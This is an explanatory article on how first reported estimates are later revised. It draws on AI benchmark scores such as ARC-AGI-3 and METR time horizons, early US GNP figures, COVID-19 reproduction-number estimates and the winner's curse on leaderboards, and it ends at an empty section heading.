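# Early estimates of AI capability: how they change as evidence accumulates, and how forecasters should weight them

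## What it means for an early estimate to shrink

The first published measurement of a quantity usually changes later. Statistical agencies announce a country's output within weeks of a quarter's end and keep correcting the figure for years. In early 2020, epidemiologists revised their estimates of COVID-19's reproduction number much faster. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models now publish dozens of first measurements with each release, and forecasters use them to judge how quickly the technology is improving. The number published with an announcement is the *first reported value*. A later number for the same quantity, after re-measurement, correction or more data, is a *revised value*. On the day of an announcement, forecasters have only the first reported value, so they need to know how revised values usually differ from it.

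On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 test, compared with 7.8% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Anyone forecasting AI progress had to decide how much to change their estimates based on this one score.

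ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published its own measurements the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, 99.9% and 62.7%. Both are correct, but they come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same bare interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve the model's reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

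A *benchmark score* is normally the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model completes correctly, though ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on how many moves the model needs compared with people. Each score applies to a particular *evaluation setup*: the prompts, tools, software, computing budget and scoring rules of the test. Forecasters also closely watch the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do on their own. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, has an AI model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, gave OpenAI's o3 model a horizon of about 110 minutes. This figure describes the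 difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work unattended, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

### Three kinds of shrinking

People who expect early estimates to "shrink" may mean that different estimates of the same quantity will move closer together (their *spread* will narrow), that the average estimate (the *level*) will fall, or that one team's margin of error will get smaller. In an invented example, five teams each estimate one model's score on one kind of task, and each states a margin of error that should cover the right answer 95% of the time.

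| | The five estimates (%) | Average | Highest minus lowest | Margin each team states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 70 | 40 | ±10 |
| Later, if only the spread narrows | 66, 68, 70, 72, 74 | 70 | 8 | ±10 |
| Later, if only the level falls | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 60 | 40 | ±10 |
| Later, if only the margins tighten | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 70 | 40 | ±4 |

A forecaster who had averaged the first five estimates would be no worse off in the second row, but one who had noticed only the 90 would see it drop to 74 at most and might conclude that early estimates run high, though these did not. The last row could mislead forecasters most, because each team has become more confident while the teams disagree exactly as much as before.

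A revision can narrow the uncertainty around an estimate while raising the estimate itself. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose 11%, from 289 minutes (interval 110 to 1,268) to 320 minutes (interval 170 to 729), and the interval became about half as wide.

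### Why estimates of one thing differ

Part of any disagreement comes from limited samples. The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and its target due to sampling alone. If a model can solve 70% of a large pool of tasks and a tester draws 100 of them at random, the standard error of the score is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 100, or about 4.6 percentage points. Testing on four times as many tasks would halve it. A 95% margin is about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

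The right standard error depends on what the score is an estimate of, its *target quantity*. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separate "benchmark accuracy", performance on the particular questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions. METR found that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If 90 tasks divided evenly in this way, with the mixed ones behaving like coin flips, and the agent attempted each task once, its expected score would be 50%. As an estimate of performance on those 90 tasks, the score would have a standard error of 3.0 points, because only the results on the mixed tasks could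 change if the test were repeated. As an estimate for all tasks of that kind, it would have a standard error of 5.3 points, because a different sample of tasks might contain more of the easy ones. NIST, the US standards institute that published the work, notes in its summary, *New Report*, that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Larger samples do not reduce the other source of disagreement, *heterogeneity*, which is the difference between estimates beyond what limited samples would produce. In the first row of the table, a margin of ±10 implies a standard error of 5, and so a variance (the square of the typical distance) of 25. The five estimates have a variance of 250. Heterogeneity accounts for the remaining 225, the square root of which is 15 points. If every team doubled its number of tasks, the standard error would fall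 to about 3.5 points, but the 15 points from heterogeneity would not change.

When an early estimate of an AI model's capability proves wrong, the suspected cause is usually the evaluation setup. In July 2026, five weeks before Astra, OpenAI's staff investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so badly on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two causes. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When the reasoning was kept and old messages were summarised, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but its explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with it. With the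 standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. With OpenAI's features, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including no reasoning effort.

Heterogeneity can therefore make an early estimate too high or too low. Sol's first value understated what the model could do in the form OpenAI deploys. Whether early values as a group run high or low depends on which setups people try first and which results they publish.

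*Regression to the mean* pulls unusually high estimates down and unusually low ones up. If twenty models can each solve exactly 70% of a pool of tasks, and each is tested on its own random 100, the best will score about 79% and the worst about 61% by luck. If all twenty are retested on fresh tasks, those two will score 70% on average, though neither model has changed. Even as these two scores move toward 70%, the group's average will stay near 70% and its scores will be as spread out as before. If the models differ in ability, extreme scores will move only part of the way back toward the average. A reader who hears only about the top scorer sees only the fall, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

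### Fixed and moving targets

All of this assumes that the early and later estimates measure the same thing. One fixed quantity is Astra's score on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games, with the standard harness, at maximum effort. Another run might give a score other than 62.7%, and the difference would show how accurate the first one was. The best score any model has reached on ARC-AGI-3, however, changes as better models appear. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI put GPT-5.5 at 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, and in September Astra scored 62.7%, all with the standard harness. The 55-point rise from Sol to Astra reflects a better model rather than an error in Sol's score.

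Rapid improvement between models can hide errors in their first reported scores. If every new model's announced score were 5 points too high, and every new model were 20 points better than the last, the record would keep climbing and no one who watched only the record would notice the error. Comparisons also go wrong when the setup changes along with the model. After the launch, the comparison that spread was 99.9% against 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage used that comparison, and gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

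It can be hard to tell when a figure has changed because it measures something different. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that a draft of the announcement sent to journalists in advance gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the live page gave 99.99%. OpenAI called adjustments between draft and final version normal. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at the "high" setting two steps below, and OpenAI's page carries the note "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". Quite possibly, the company switched from one row of the table to the other without any new measurement. Other figures on the page changed in ways that are harder to explain. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% within about a day. The company told Forlini that most evaluations carry noise of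 a few percentage points.

METR's January 2026 update falls somewhere in between. It added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and altered 53, and METR acknowledges a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". The old and new horizons are similar enough in meaning to compare, but part of the gap between them comes from the new mix of tasks and is little evidence of errors in the old numbers.

### The revision slope

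Given a collection of first reported values and the revised values that followed, one can ask how much of a first value tends to survive. Put the first values on the horizontal axis of a graph and the revised values on the vertical, and fit a straight line:

revised value = *a* + *b* × first reported value

The number *b* is the *revision slope*. If *b* is 1 and *a* is 0, a forecaster should use first values unadjusted. If *b* is 1 and *a* is −10, first values are 10 points too high on average, and a forecaster should subtract 10 from each. If *b* is below 1, the further a first value lies from the average, the more a forecaster should pull it back.

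The idea comes from economics. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, described two extremes for the first estimates of US gross national product (GNP), a measure of the country's output. In the "noise" case, a first estimate is the final figure plus a random measuring error. The highest first estimates then tend to be those with the largest upward errors, and later revisions remove the errors, so the slope is below 1. In the "news" case, the first estimate is the best forecast of the final figure that the agency could make from what it knew, so it already includes any discount. Revisions then reflect only information that arrived afterwards, so nobody could have predicted them from the first estimate, and the slope is 1.

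They compared growth rates published about 15 days after the end of each quarter with the figures that stood in February 1985. To keep the target fixed, they used series with one consistent definition of GNP. They ended their main sample in 1982 to leave time for later revisions, since a slope near 1 means little if the figures have barely had time to change. They regressed the revision, rather than the revised value, on the first estimate, so adding 1 to their coefficients gives the revision slope: 1.10 for growth in current dollars and 0.99 after adjustment for inflation. Neither differs significantly from 1, but the test was weak because it covered only 27 quarters, and the usual margin of error puts the first slope between about 0.9 and 1.3. They also checked how much growth rates varied from quarter to quarter, which should fall with revision under noise and rise under news. The standard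 deviation of inflation-adjusted growth rose from 3.8 points in the earliest estimates to 4.6 in the final ones, which agrees with the first test.

The early figures had large errors even though the slope was 1. When the first estimate was zero growth, the 80% confidence interval for the final figure ran from −2.8% to +2.8%. Discounting the early figures would not have reduced these errors.

First announcements of the US money stock, by contrast, behaved as noise. Mankiw and Shapiro suggest that the difference came from how the agencies prepared their figures. Staff at the agency responsible for GNP met to judge and adjust their estimates before release, but the Federal Reserve, which controls the money stock as well as measuring it, may have been reluctant to do the same. If they are right, the slope depends on whether and how the publisher adjusts a number before releasing it. Benchmark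 scores are usually plain averages that nobody has adjusted towards expectations, so there is some reason to expect AI results to look more like the money figures.

Suppose five models have first reported scores of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%, and careful re-testing under the same setup gives 39, 42, 51, 56 and 62%. Both sets average 50%. A line fitted to the revised scores against the first scores has a slope of 0.6, so first scores kept about 60% of their distance from the average. If a similar sixth model first scores 65%, which is 15 points above the average, the best guess for its revised score is 50 + 0.6 × 15, or 59%. A first score of 35% would rise to 41%.

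If the re-tests had returned 24, 37, 50, 63 and 76%, the slope would be 1.3 and the best guess for the sixth model would be 69.5%. A slope above 1 means that the high first values were too low and the low ones too high. This can happen when publishers have already discounted their numbers too heavily, or when the first method of measurement understates real differences. METR's 2026 update roughly fits this pattern. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4, among the shortest, fell by 35% and 57%, while that of GPT-5, among the longest, rose by 55%.

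## The reproduction number of COVID-19 in 2020

The *basic reproduction number*, or R0, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak grows if R0 is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. R0 also determines how much of a population must be immune before an epidemic shrinks without other measures. This threshold is 1 − 1/R0, which is 29% for an R0 of 1.4, 60% for 2.5 and 78% for 4.5, so governments in early 2020 wanted a figure quickly.

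On 23 January 2020, when China had confirmed 557 cases, the World Health Organization's emergency committee heard a "preliminary R0 estimate of 1.4-2.5" (WHO, 2020). The same day, a study of 41 early cases in Wuhan put the number at 0.3, too low to sustain an epidemic. *Early reports of epidemiological parameters of the COVID-19 pandemic* lists 90 estimates, ranging from 0.3 to 14.8, from 52 studies that appeared by the end of April. About 37% of the estimates were between 2 and 3, another 22% were between 3 and 4, and the remaining two-fifths were below 2 or above 4.

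The usual account is that these estimates were volatile at first and then settled. The published record supports only part of it.

### From a growth rate to R0

Epidemiologists can rarely observe who infected whom, so they usually calculate R0 from other quantities. One is the epidemic's growth rate, *r*, which they estimate from case counts. If cases double every five days, *r* is ln(2)/5, or about 0.14 per day. Another is the mean generation interval, *G*, the average time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. Researchers can estimate *G* from contact tracing, but at the start of an outbreak they often use a value from a similar disease.

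If every generation interval lasted exactly *G* days, new infections would multiply by R0 every *G* days. With an interval of five days and cases doubling every five days, R0 would be 2. With an interval of eight days, each person would have to infect about three others to produce the same growth, because each generation takes longer. Real intervals vary, however. People who pass the virus on quickly start new chains of infection early, which speeds up the epidemic, so the same growth requires fewer infections per person. A standard formula takes account of this:

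R0 = (1 + *k* × *r* × *G*)^(1/*k*)

Here *k* measures how variable the interval is: it is the variance of the interval divided by the square of its mean. When *k* is 0, all intervals are equal and the formula becomes e^(*rG*). When *k* is 1, there are many short intervals and a few very long ones, and it becomes 1 + *rG*. With *r* at 0.14, the formula gives these values:

| Mean generation interval | *k* = 0 | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 |
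|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 days | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

The same case counts therefore give an R0 anywhere from 1.7 to 3.1. Narrowing this range would take better information about the generation interval rather than more case counts, because the example already treats the growth rate as known.

In early 2020 the growth rate was uncertain too. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* (Biggerstaff, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the work available by 6 March and found estimated doubling times from 2.3 to 7.4 days. With *G* at 8 days and *k* at 0.5, those extremes give R0 values of 4.9 and 1.9, respectively.

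### Seven estimates from four days

Park, Bolker and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling early-outbreak estimates of the basic reproductive number and its uncertainty*, used the formula to find out why the first estimates disagreed. They compared seven analyses of the Wuhan outbreak that appeared online between 23 and 26 January, with Bedford, Imai, Liu, Read, Riou, Zhao and Majumder as first authors. All seven teams assumed exponential growth, so Park and colleagues could split each R0 into *r*, *G* and *k*. Most teams had not reported a growth rate, so Park's group solved the formula for *r*. The last column below gives the growth rate calculated in the same way from each team's central figures.

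| First author | R0 (stated range) | *G* (days) | *k* | Implied *r* (per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedford | 1.5–3.5 | 10 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Imai | 2.6 (1.5–3.5) | 8.4 | not stated; 0.5 used | 0.15 |
| Liu | 2.92 (2.28–3.67) | 8.4 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Read | 3.8 (3.6–4.0) | 7.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Riou | 2.2 (1.4–3.8) | 7–14 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Zhao | 5.47 (4.16–7.10) | 7.6–8.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Majumder | 2.0–3.1 | 6–10 | 0 | 0.11 |

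Read's team estimated R0 at 3.8 and Zhao's at 5.47, although both estimates correspond to cases growing at a rate of about 0.25 per day. Most of the gap comes from the variability each team assumed (*k*). If Zhao's team had used the same *k* as Read's, their R0 would have been about 4.

Agreement between estimates could also mislead. The Bedford, Imai and Riou analyses all started from the same estimate of total cases in Wuhan, so their similar results were weaker evidence than three independent results would have been. Park and colleagues warn that their method does not correct for shared data. Adding more models of the same outbreak makes a pooled estimate look more precise even when the models contain no new information.

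Averaging the three components across the seven studies gave a growth rate of 0.17 per day (95% interval 0.12 to 0.25), a mean generation interval of 8.5 days (7.6 to 9.6) and a *k* of 0.50 (0.26 to 1.10). These imply an R0 of 3.0, with an interval from 2.1 to 4.6. This is wider than the intervals in six of the seven studies, so Park and colleagues called many of the early estimates overconfident. Every team had treated *k* as a known constant, but the values they chose ranged from 0 to 1. At least one had also fitted its model to cumulative case counts. Each day's count includes all the earlier ones, so treating the counts as separate observations makes the margin of error too small.

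This kind of overconfidence can get worse as data accumulate. Park's group repeated the calculation with the uncertainty in the growth rate cut to a quarter, as might happen after a few more weeks of case counts. An interval for R0 that reflected only uncertainty in the growth rate became very narrow, even though the generation interval was no better known than before.

Several of the seven teams soon revised their figures. On 28 January, Read's team lowered its estimate from 3.8 to 3.11. The new interval, 2.39 to 4.13, was more than four times as wide as the first, and the new estimate lay outside the old interval. Zhao's team had already shown that its estimate of 5.47 would fall to 3.30 if reporting had doubled between 17 January, when officials released diagnostic guidelines, and 20 January. The version the team published on 30 January gave a range of 2.24 to 3.58. Riou and Althaus kept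 their estimate of 2.2.

Liu's estimate went up. *Assessment of basic reproductive number for COVID-19 at global level* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lists a later version of the same preprint, with data to 7 February, and gives its estimate as 4.5 for China as a whole (4.4 to 4.6). Using the middle of Zhao's published range, a line fitted to these four pairs of first and revised values has a slope of about zero, so a high first value did not predict a high revised one in this group. However, four pairs are far too few to rule out a slope of 1, and Liu's two versions covered different periods.

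### Preprints and journals

Preprints, papers posted before peer review, dominated the first weeks. Google searches for the reproduction number peaked on 27 January, two days before the first peer-reviewed estimate appeared. A later version of Read and colleagues' *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)* cites an average of 3.6 (2.7 to 4.5) for the early preprints and 2.5 (2.2 to 2.9) for the early peer-reviewed studies. Two very high estimates account for much of the difference; without them, the preprint average was about 3.0. A month later, the highest estimates still came from preprints. For Hubei, the province that contains Wuhan, Biggerstaff and colleagues found central estimates from 2.1 to 5.1 in peer-reviewed papers and from 2.0 to 7.7 in preprints.

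The journals' lower R0 values may have been closer to one another partly because they shared an error. *A Systematic Review of COVID-19 Epidemiology Based on Current Evidence* lists three doubling times from journal articles that used data from January (6.4, 7.3 and 7.4 days) and two from preprints (4.6 and 2.9 days). Later work on Wuhan favoured the faster growth reported in the preprints, which suggests that the difference did not come from peer review removing exaggerated results.

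### Did the estimates settle?

*Reliability of Early Estimates of the Basic Reproduction Number of COVID-19* (Dhungel, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) is the largest test of the usual account. It found 151 studies published between December 2019 and September 2020 that estimated R0, and pooled the 81 that gave an interval around the estimate. The values ranged from 0.4 to 12.58, and the pooled value was 2.66 (95% interval 2.41 to 2.94).

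That narrow interval is for the average of the studies and doesn't show how much they disagreed. Dhungel and colleagues estimated the variance between studies at 0.31 on a logarithmic scale, which means that a typical study's underlying value differed from the average by a factor of about 1.7. If the values follow a bell curve on that scale, 95% of them would lie between roughly 0.9 and 7.9. This wider range was the relevant one for anyone reading a single new study in 2020.

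Dhungel's team also grouped the estimates by month of publication. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, shows roughly how far apart the individual estimates were. It is the width of the average's interval (on the logarithmic scale) multiplied by the square root of the number of estimates, because averaging more estimates narrows the interval.

| Month published | Number of estimates | Pooled R0 (95% interval) | Typical factor between one estimate and the pooled value |
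|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8 | 3.87 (2.97–5.03) | 1.5 |
| February | 11 | 2.90 (1.92–4.37) | 2.0 |
| March | 6 | 3.18 (2.28–4.45) | 1.5 |
| April | 11 | 3.37 (1.93–5.89) | 2.6 |
| May | 26 | 2.22 (1.74–2.85) | 1.9 |
| June | 11 | 2.12 (1.58–2.86) | 1.7 |
| July | 40 | 2.83 (2.43–3.28) | 1.6 |
| August | 6 | 2.04 (1.70–2.45) | 1.3 |
| September | 8 | 2.27 (2.12–2.43) | 1.1 |

Estimates of the reproduction number fell by almost half between January and August, from 3.87 to 2.04, but not steadily. In July, which has by far the most estimates, the figure was back at 2.83, close to February's. Studies published in April disagreed more than those published in January, but the spread later narrowed. The estimates from August and September look settled, though there are only 14 of them.

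Month of publication is a poor measure of how much evidence a study had, because a paper from August might use two weeks of data from a country where the virus had just arrived. Dhungel and colleagues therefore also grouped the estimates by length of data. The pooled R0 was 2.74 for studies with up to two weeks of data, 2.70 for two weeks to a month, 2.45 for one to two months and 2.86 for more than two months. The typical factor between an estimate and its group's average, calculated as in the table, was about 1.5, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.5, in the same order. Neither the pooled R0 nor the spread fell steadily with longer periods of data, and significant heterogeneity remained in every group.

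Choice of method explains a good deal of the disagreement. Yu's tables include one team that applied five methods to the same outbreak, Wuhan between 10 and 23 January:

| Method | R0 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential Bayesian | 1.68 | 1.09–2.33 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2.65 | 2.64–2.67 |
| Compartmental model | 3.55 | 2.97–4.21 |
| Exponential growth | 5.54 | 5.07–6.06 |
| Time-dependent | 5.95 | 4.96–7.03 |

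Only the last two intervals overlap. The second result is precise to within 0.02, but a reader could infer almost nothing from it about what the other methods would give.

Pooled estimates still depend on researchers' choices. Yu and colleagues reported a global R0 of 4.08, against Dhungel's 2.66. They used only studies based on exponential growth and left out a Korean estimate of 0.48, made before the country's outbreak grew rapidly. Including it lowered their figure to 3.42. Leaving it out was reasonable, but that choice about one country changed the global estimate by more than the width of Dhungel's interval.

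### Why the average fell

Part of the fall after January could have come from a change in which countries researchers studied. The first papers were about China, especially Wuhan, where the pooled R0 in Dhungel's analysis was 3.40. Later papers covered much of the world. Dhungel and colleagues did not break down each month's estimates by country, so their results show only roughly how much this change contributed.

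The pooled value was 3.02 for China and 2.24 for the group labelled "other" countries. If every January estimate had come from China and every August estimate from the "other" group, the switch alone would have lowered the average by 0.78, about 43% of the observed fall of 1.83. If the January estimates had all come from Wuhan, where the pooled value was 3.40, the share would be about 63%. It would be smaller if the switch was only partial, and larger if the later estimates came from places with particularly low values, such as India at 1.91. More estimates from the United States (4.09) or the United Kingdom (3.43) could have raised the average, although each of those pooled values rests on five estimates or fewer. The change of countries probably accounts for a substantial part of the fall, but these figures are not enough to show whether it accounts for most of it.

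Measures against the virus changed the number being estimated. R0 describes spread before people react, but case data that run past the start of a lockdown also reflect the reaction. China closed off Wuhan on 23 January. Biggerstaff and colleagues found that studies of Hubei that explicitly modelled these restrictions gave lower values, from 1.0 to 2.9. In Dhungel's analysis, the pooled R0 was 3.34 for data ending in January, 2.23 for February and 2.18 for March. It then rose to 2.69–2.80 for data ending in April, May and June. A lockdown in China followed by new outbreaks elsewhere might produce that rise, but a steady correction of early errors would not.

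Dhungel's team tried to exclude reproduction numbers for periods after such measures began, but the studies they kept may still have included some of the measures' effects. The generation interval was also changing. *Epidemiological parameters of COVID-19 and its implication for infectivity among patients* gives a median interval in China of 4.8 days before 25 January and 3.7 days afterward. A team that kept using the longer value would have overestimated R0 in the later period.

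Estimates of R0 can also fall because of the statistical method, even when nothing about the disease has changed. O'Driscoll, Harry and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparative Analysis of Statistical Methods to Estimate the Reproduction Number*, simulated epidemics with a known, constant R0 and applied seven common methods to the case counts, a few weeks at a time. They used a generation interval of 20 days, typical of Zika, and supplied the methods with the correct value. Most estimates were too high at first. The average error ranged across methods from 0.68 to 1.29 after six weeks, or about two generations of infection, and from 0.32 to 0.48 after 15 weeks. These figures come from simulations with no random noise and a constant rate of reporting, so poor data cannot explain the bias.

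As the simulated epidemics went on, the methods' estimates of R0 fell. Their 95% intervals narrowed faster than their errors shrank, so the intervals became less likely to contain the true value. At six weeks they contained it in 46% to 96% of simulations, depending on the method, and at 15 weeks in only 25% to 75%.

O'Driscoll and colleagues suspect that this happened in China. Liu's team estimated that the reproduction number fell from 7.93 on 29 December 2019 to 2.60 on 18 January 2020, and attributed the fall to control measures. But most of the fall came before 2 January, when no significant measures were in place.

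The change in countries and the lockdowns look like more important causes of the fall across the whole literature than this bias. If the bias had been the main cause, studies with the shortest data should have produced clearly higher values. COVID-19's generation interval was much shorter than Zika's, so two generations took at most about two and a half weeks. But Dhungel's pooled value was 2.74 for studies with up to two weeks of data and 2.86 for those with more than two months. The groups covered different places and used different methods, which could hide a moderate bias.

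### The correction to 1.82

Dhungel and colleagues also plotted each estimate against its precision. If the studies differed only by chance, the less precise estimates would scatter evenly on both sides of the average, but they leaned towards high values. This *small-study effect* can arise if researchers or journals are less likely to publish low results.

Trim-and-fill estimates what the average would be with unpublished studies included, if their absence caused the imbalance. It sets aside the most extreme estimates on the crowded side until the plot is symmetrical, and finds the new centre. It then puts those estimates back, adds an imaginary study opposite each one, and recalculates the average. For COVID-19, this lowered the pooled R0 from 2.66 to 1.82, with an interval from 1.74 to 1.91.

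Dhungel's team thought an R0 of 1.82 was too low given how the virus had behaved in many countries, and the growth formula supports them. With the generation interval and *k* that Park and colleagues pooled, cases would double every 8.4 days at that R0, slower than any estimate in Biggerstaff's review. With a generation interval of 4.8 days, they would double every 4.8 days, which is within the review's range but still too slow for the worst outbreaks. Park and colleagues discuss a study of 11 European countries that implied growth of 0.27 per day, or a doubling every 2.6 days.

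The imaginary studies are also implausible. On the logarithmic scale that Dhungel's team used, with a centre of 1.82, the mirror image of an estimate of 5.5 is 0.6. The correction is right only if researchers found many values like this and left them unpublished while the epidemic was obviously growing. About 6% of the values the team collected were below 1, so some low estimates did get published. Real differences between outbreaks could produce the same lopsided plot. If a fast outbreak attracts several hurried studies with little data, imprecise estimates will tend to be high even if every estimate is published.

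### Why the WHO's range proved low

Nearly all the later averages were above the WHO's range of 1.4 to 2.5. A reader who suspected that early numbers run high would have trusted that range over the alarming preprints. Dhungel's average was 2.66 and Park's was 3.0. *SARS-CoV-2 incidence monitoring and statistical estimation* describes a review of 12 studies up to 7 February that found a mean of 3.28 and a median of 2.79.

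The first analyses probably underestimated how fast the virus was spreading. Initial work on Wuhan put the doubling time at six to seven days and R0 at 2.2 to 2.7, according to Sanche, Lin and colleagues (2020). Their paper, *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, combined individual case reports from across China with domestic travel data and concluded that infections had been doubling every 2.3 to 3.3 days. Assuming six to nine days between the start of one person's symptoms and the start of symptoms in someone they infected, they estimated R0 at 5.7, with an interval of 3.8 to 8.9.

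Sanche et al.'s growth rate has held up better than their R0. Most early teams used generation intervals of 7.5 to 8.4 days, and the upper figure came from SARS, a related disease. If the median of 4.8 days from the Chinese case data is close to the true mean, and *k* is 0.5, then Sanche's doubling times imply an R0 of only 2.3 to 3.0. The early analyses seem to have underestimated growth and overestimated the generation interval, and these errors partly cancelled out. This would explain why an R0 of 2.5 can look reasonable today even though the epidemic grew about twice as fast as the first studies suggested.

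The bottom of the WHO's range is harder to defend. Even with the short interval, an R0 of 1.4 would mean that cases doubled only every nine days. For a government deciding how strongly to respond, a low estimate was riskier than a high one, though it may have seemed the more cautious number to announce when there were 557 confirmed cases.

Dhungel and colleagues argue that officials did choose convenient values. In March 2020, British officials cited a herd immunity threshold of 60%, which corresponds to an R0 of 2.5. At the time, only 31% of published estimates were that low. The researchers' second example is weaker. They say the US target of vaccinating 70% of adults in 2021 also implied an R0 below 2.5, but a threshold of 70% corresponds to an R0 of 3.3.

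Some researchers thought the true value was much higher. Katul, Mrad and colleagues (2020), in *Global convergence of COVID-19 basic reproduction number*, compared the early spread of the virus in 57 countries and concluded that R0 without controls was 4.5. The "convergence" in the title is between countries, so the result isn't evidence that estimates settled over time. They fitted the countries' case counts with a simple model in which R0 equals 1 plus the product of the growth rate and the time people remain infectious. Their line through the early data has a growth rate of 0.25 per day, close to what Read's and Zhao's figures had implied in January.

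The rest of the 4.5 comes from assuming that people are infectious for 14 days. Katul and colleagues took that number from the average time between first symptoms and recovery in mild cases, but people can recover long after they stop infecting others. In the Chinese case data, infectivity peaked a day before symptoms began. With an infectious period of seven days, the same growth rate and model would give an R0 of 2.75.

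## How picking out the highest result exaggerates it

High AI results are visibly singled out, whereas it is unclear whether researchers held back low estimates of R0 in 2020. Leaderboards put the best score at the top, and news reports are mostly about records. Results picked this way are prone to the winner's curse, a term from auctions. When several bidders estimate the value of the same thing, the winner has usually overestimated it.

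### The highest of several equal scores

Suppose two models can each solve 79% of a large pool of questions, and a tester gives each model its own random sample of 500. The standard error of each score is 1.8 percentage points. Neither score is biased, since each is about as likely to be above 79% as below it.

The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. With scores of 78 and 82, for example, the average is 80 and half the gap is 2. Over many repetitions the average of the two scores comes out at the true 79%, but the gap is never negative, so the higher score is too high by half the average gap. For two independent scores, one score minus the other has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, standard errors. This difference follows a bell curve around zero, so its average size is 0.80 standard deviations, or 1.13 standard errors. On average, the higher score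 therefore exceeds the truth by half of that, or 0.56 standard errors.

With more models, the highest score stays below a given level only if every score does. Each score has a 93.3% chance of staying below a level 1.5 standard errors above the truth. The chance that ten independent scores all stay below that level is 0.933 to the tenth power, or 50%. So half the time, the highest score among ten equally good models is at least 1.5 standard errors too high. The average excess is slightly larger, at 1.54 standard errors, because the highest score is occasionally much too high.

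| Number of equally good models | Expected excess of the highest score (standard errors) | The same in points, for 500 questions and a true score of 79% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.6 |

With ten models, the top score would average about 81.8% and the bottom one about 76.2%. Going from ten models to a hundred adds only 1.8 points to the excess. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the excess, just as it halves the standard error.

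### Shared questions and real differences

Most leaderboards have a smaller excess than this, for two reasons. One is that the models normally answer the same questions. If those 500 happen to be easier than the pool, all the scores rise together and the order stays the same. Only luck that the models don't share affects which one comes first. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is the figure in the table multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For ten models, it falls from 2.8 points to 2.0 when ρ is 0.5, and to 1.3 when ρ is 0.8.

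Some correlation is likely even between unrelated models, because they tend to get the same questions wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of AI testing, gives an example in which testing two models on the same questions cuts the variance of the difference between their scores by a third. With that much correlation, the excess for ten models would be 2.3 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) describes the limiting case, in which two models' results are perfectly correlated and the noise in the difference between them can disappear. An easy set of questions still raises every model's score, but a hard set is just as likely, so shared luck adds nothing to the average excess.

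Picking the highest score exaggerates it less when the models differ more in ability. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with two models and 500 tasks. If their true success rates are 50% and 50.5%, the winning score is 1.25 percentage points too high on average, almost exactly as much as with two equal models, and the worse model wins 43% of the time. If the rates are 50% and 60%, the better model nearly always wins whether or not it was lucky, so the winning score is only 0.008 points too high on average.

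The winner's curse is negligible when one model has a large lead. Luck in the choice of games, for example, had almost nothing to do with GPT-6 Astra's 55-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. The error matters when several models have similar scores, which is common at the top of an established leaderboard.

### How much it inflates real leaderboards

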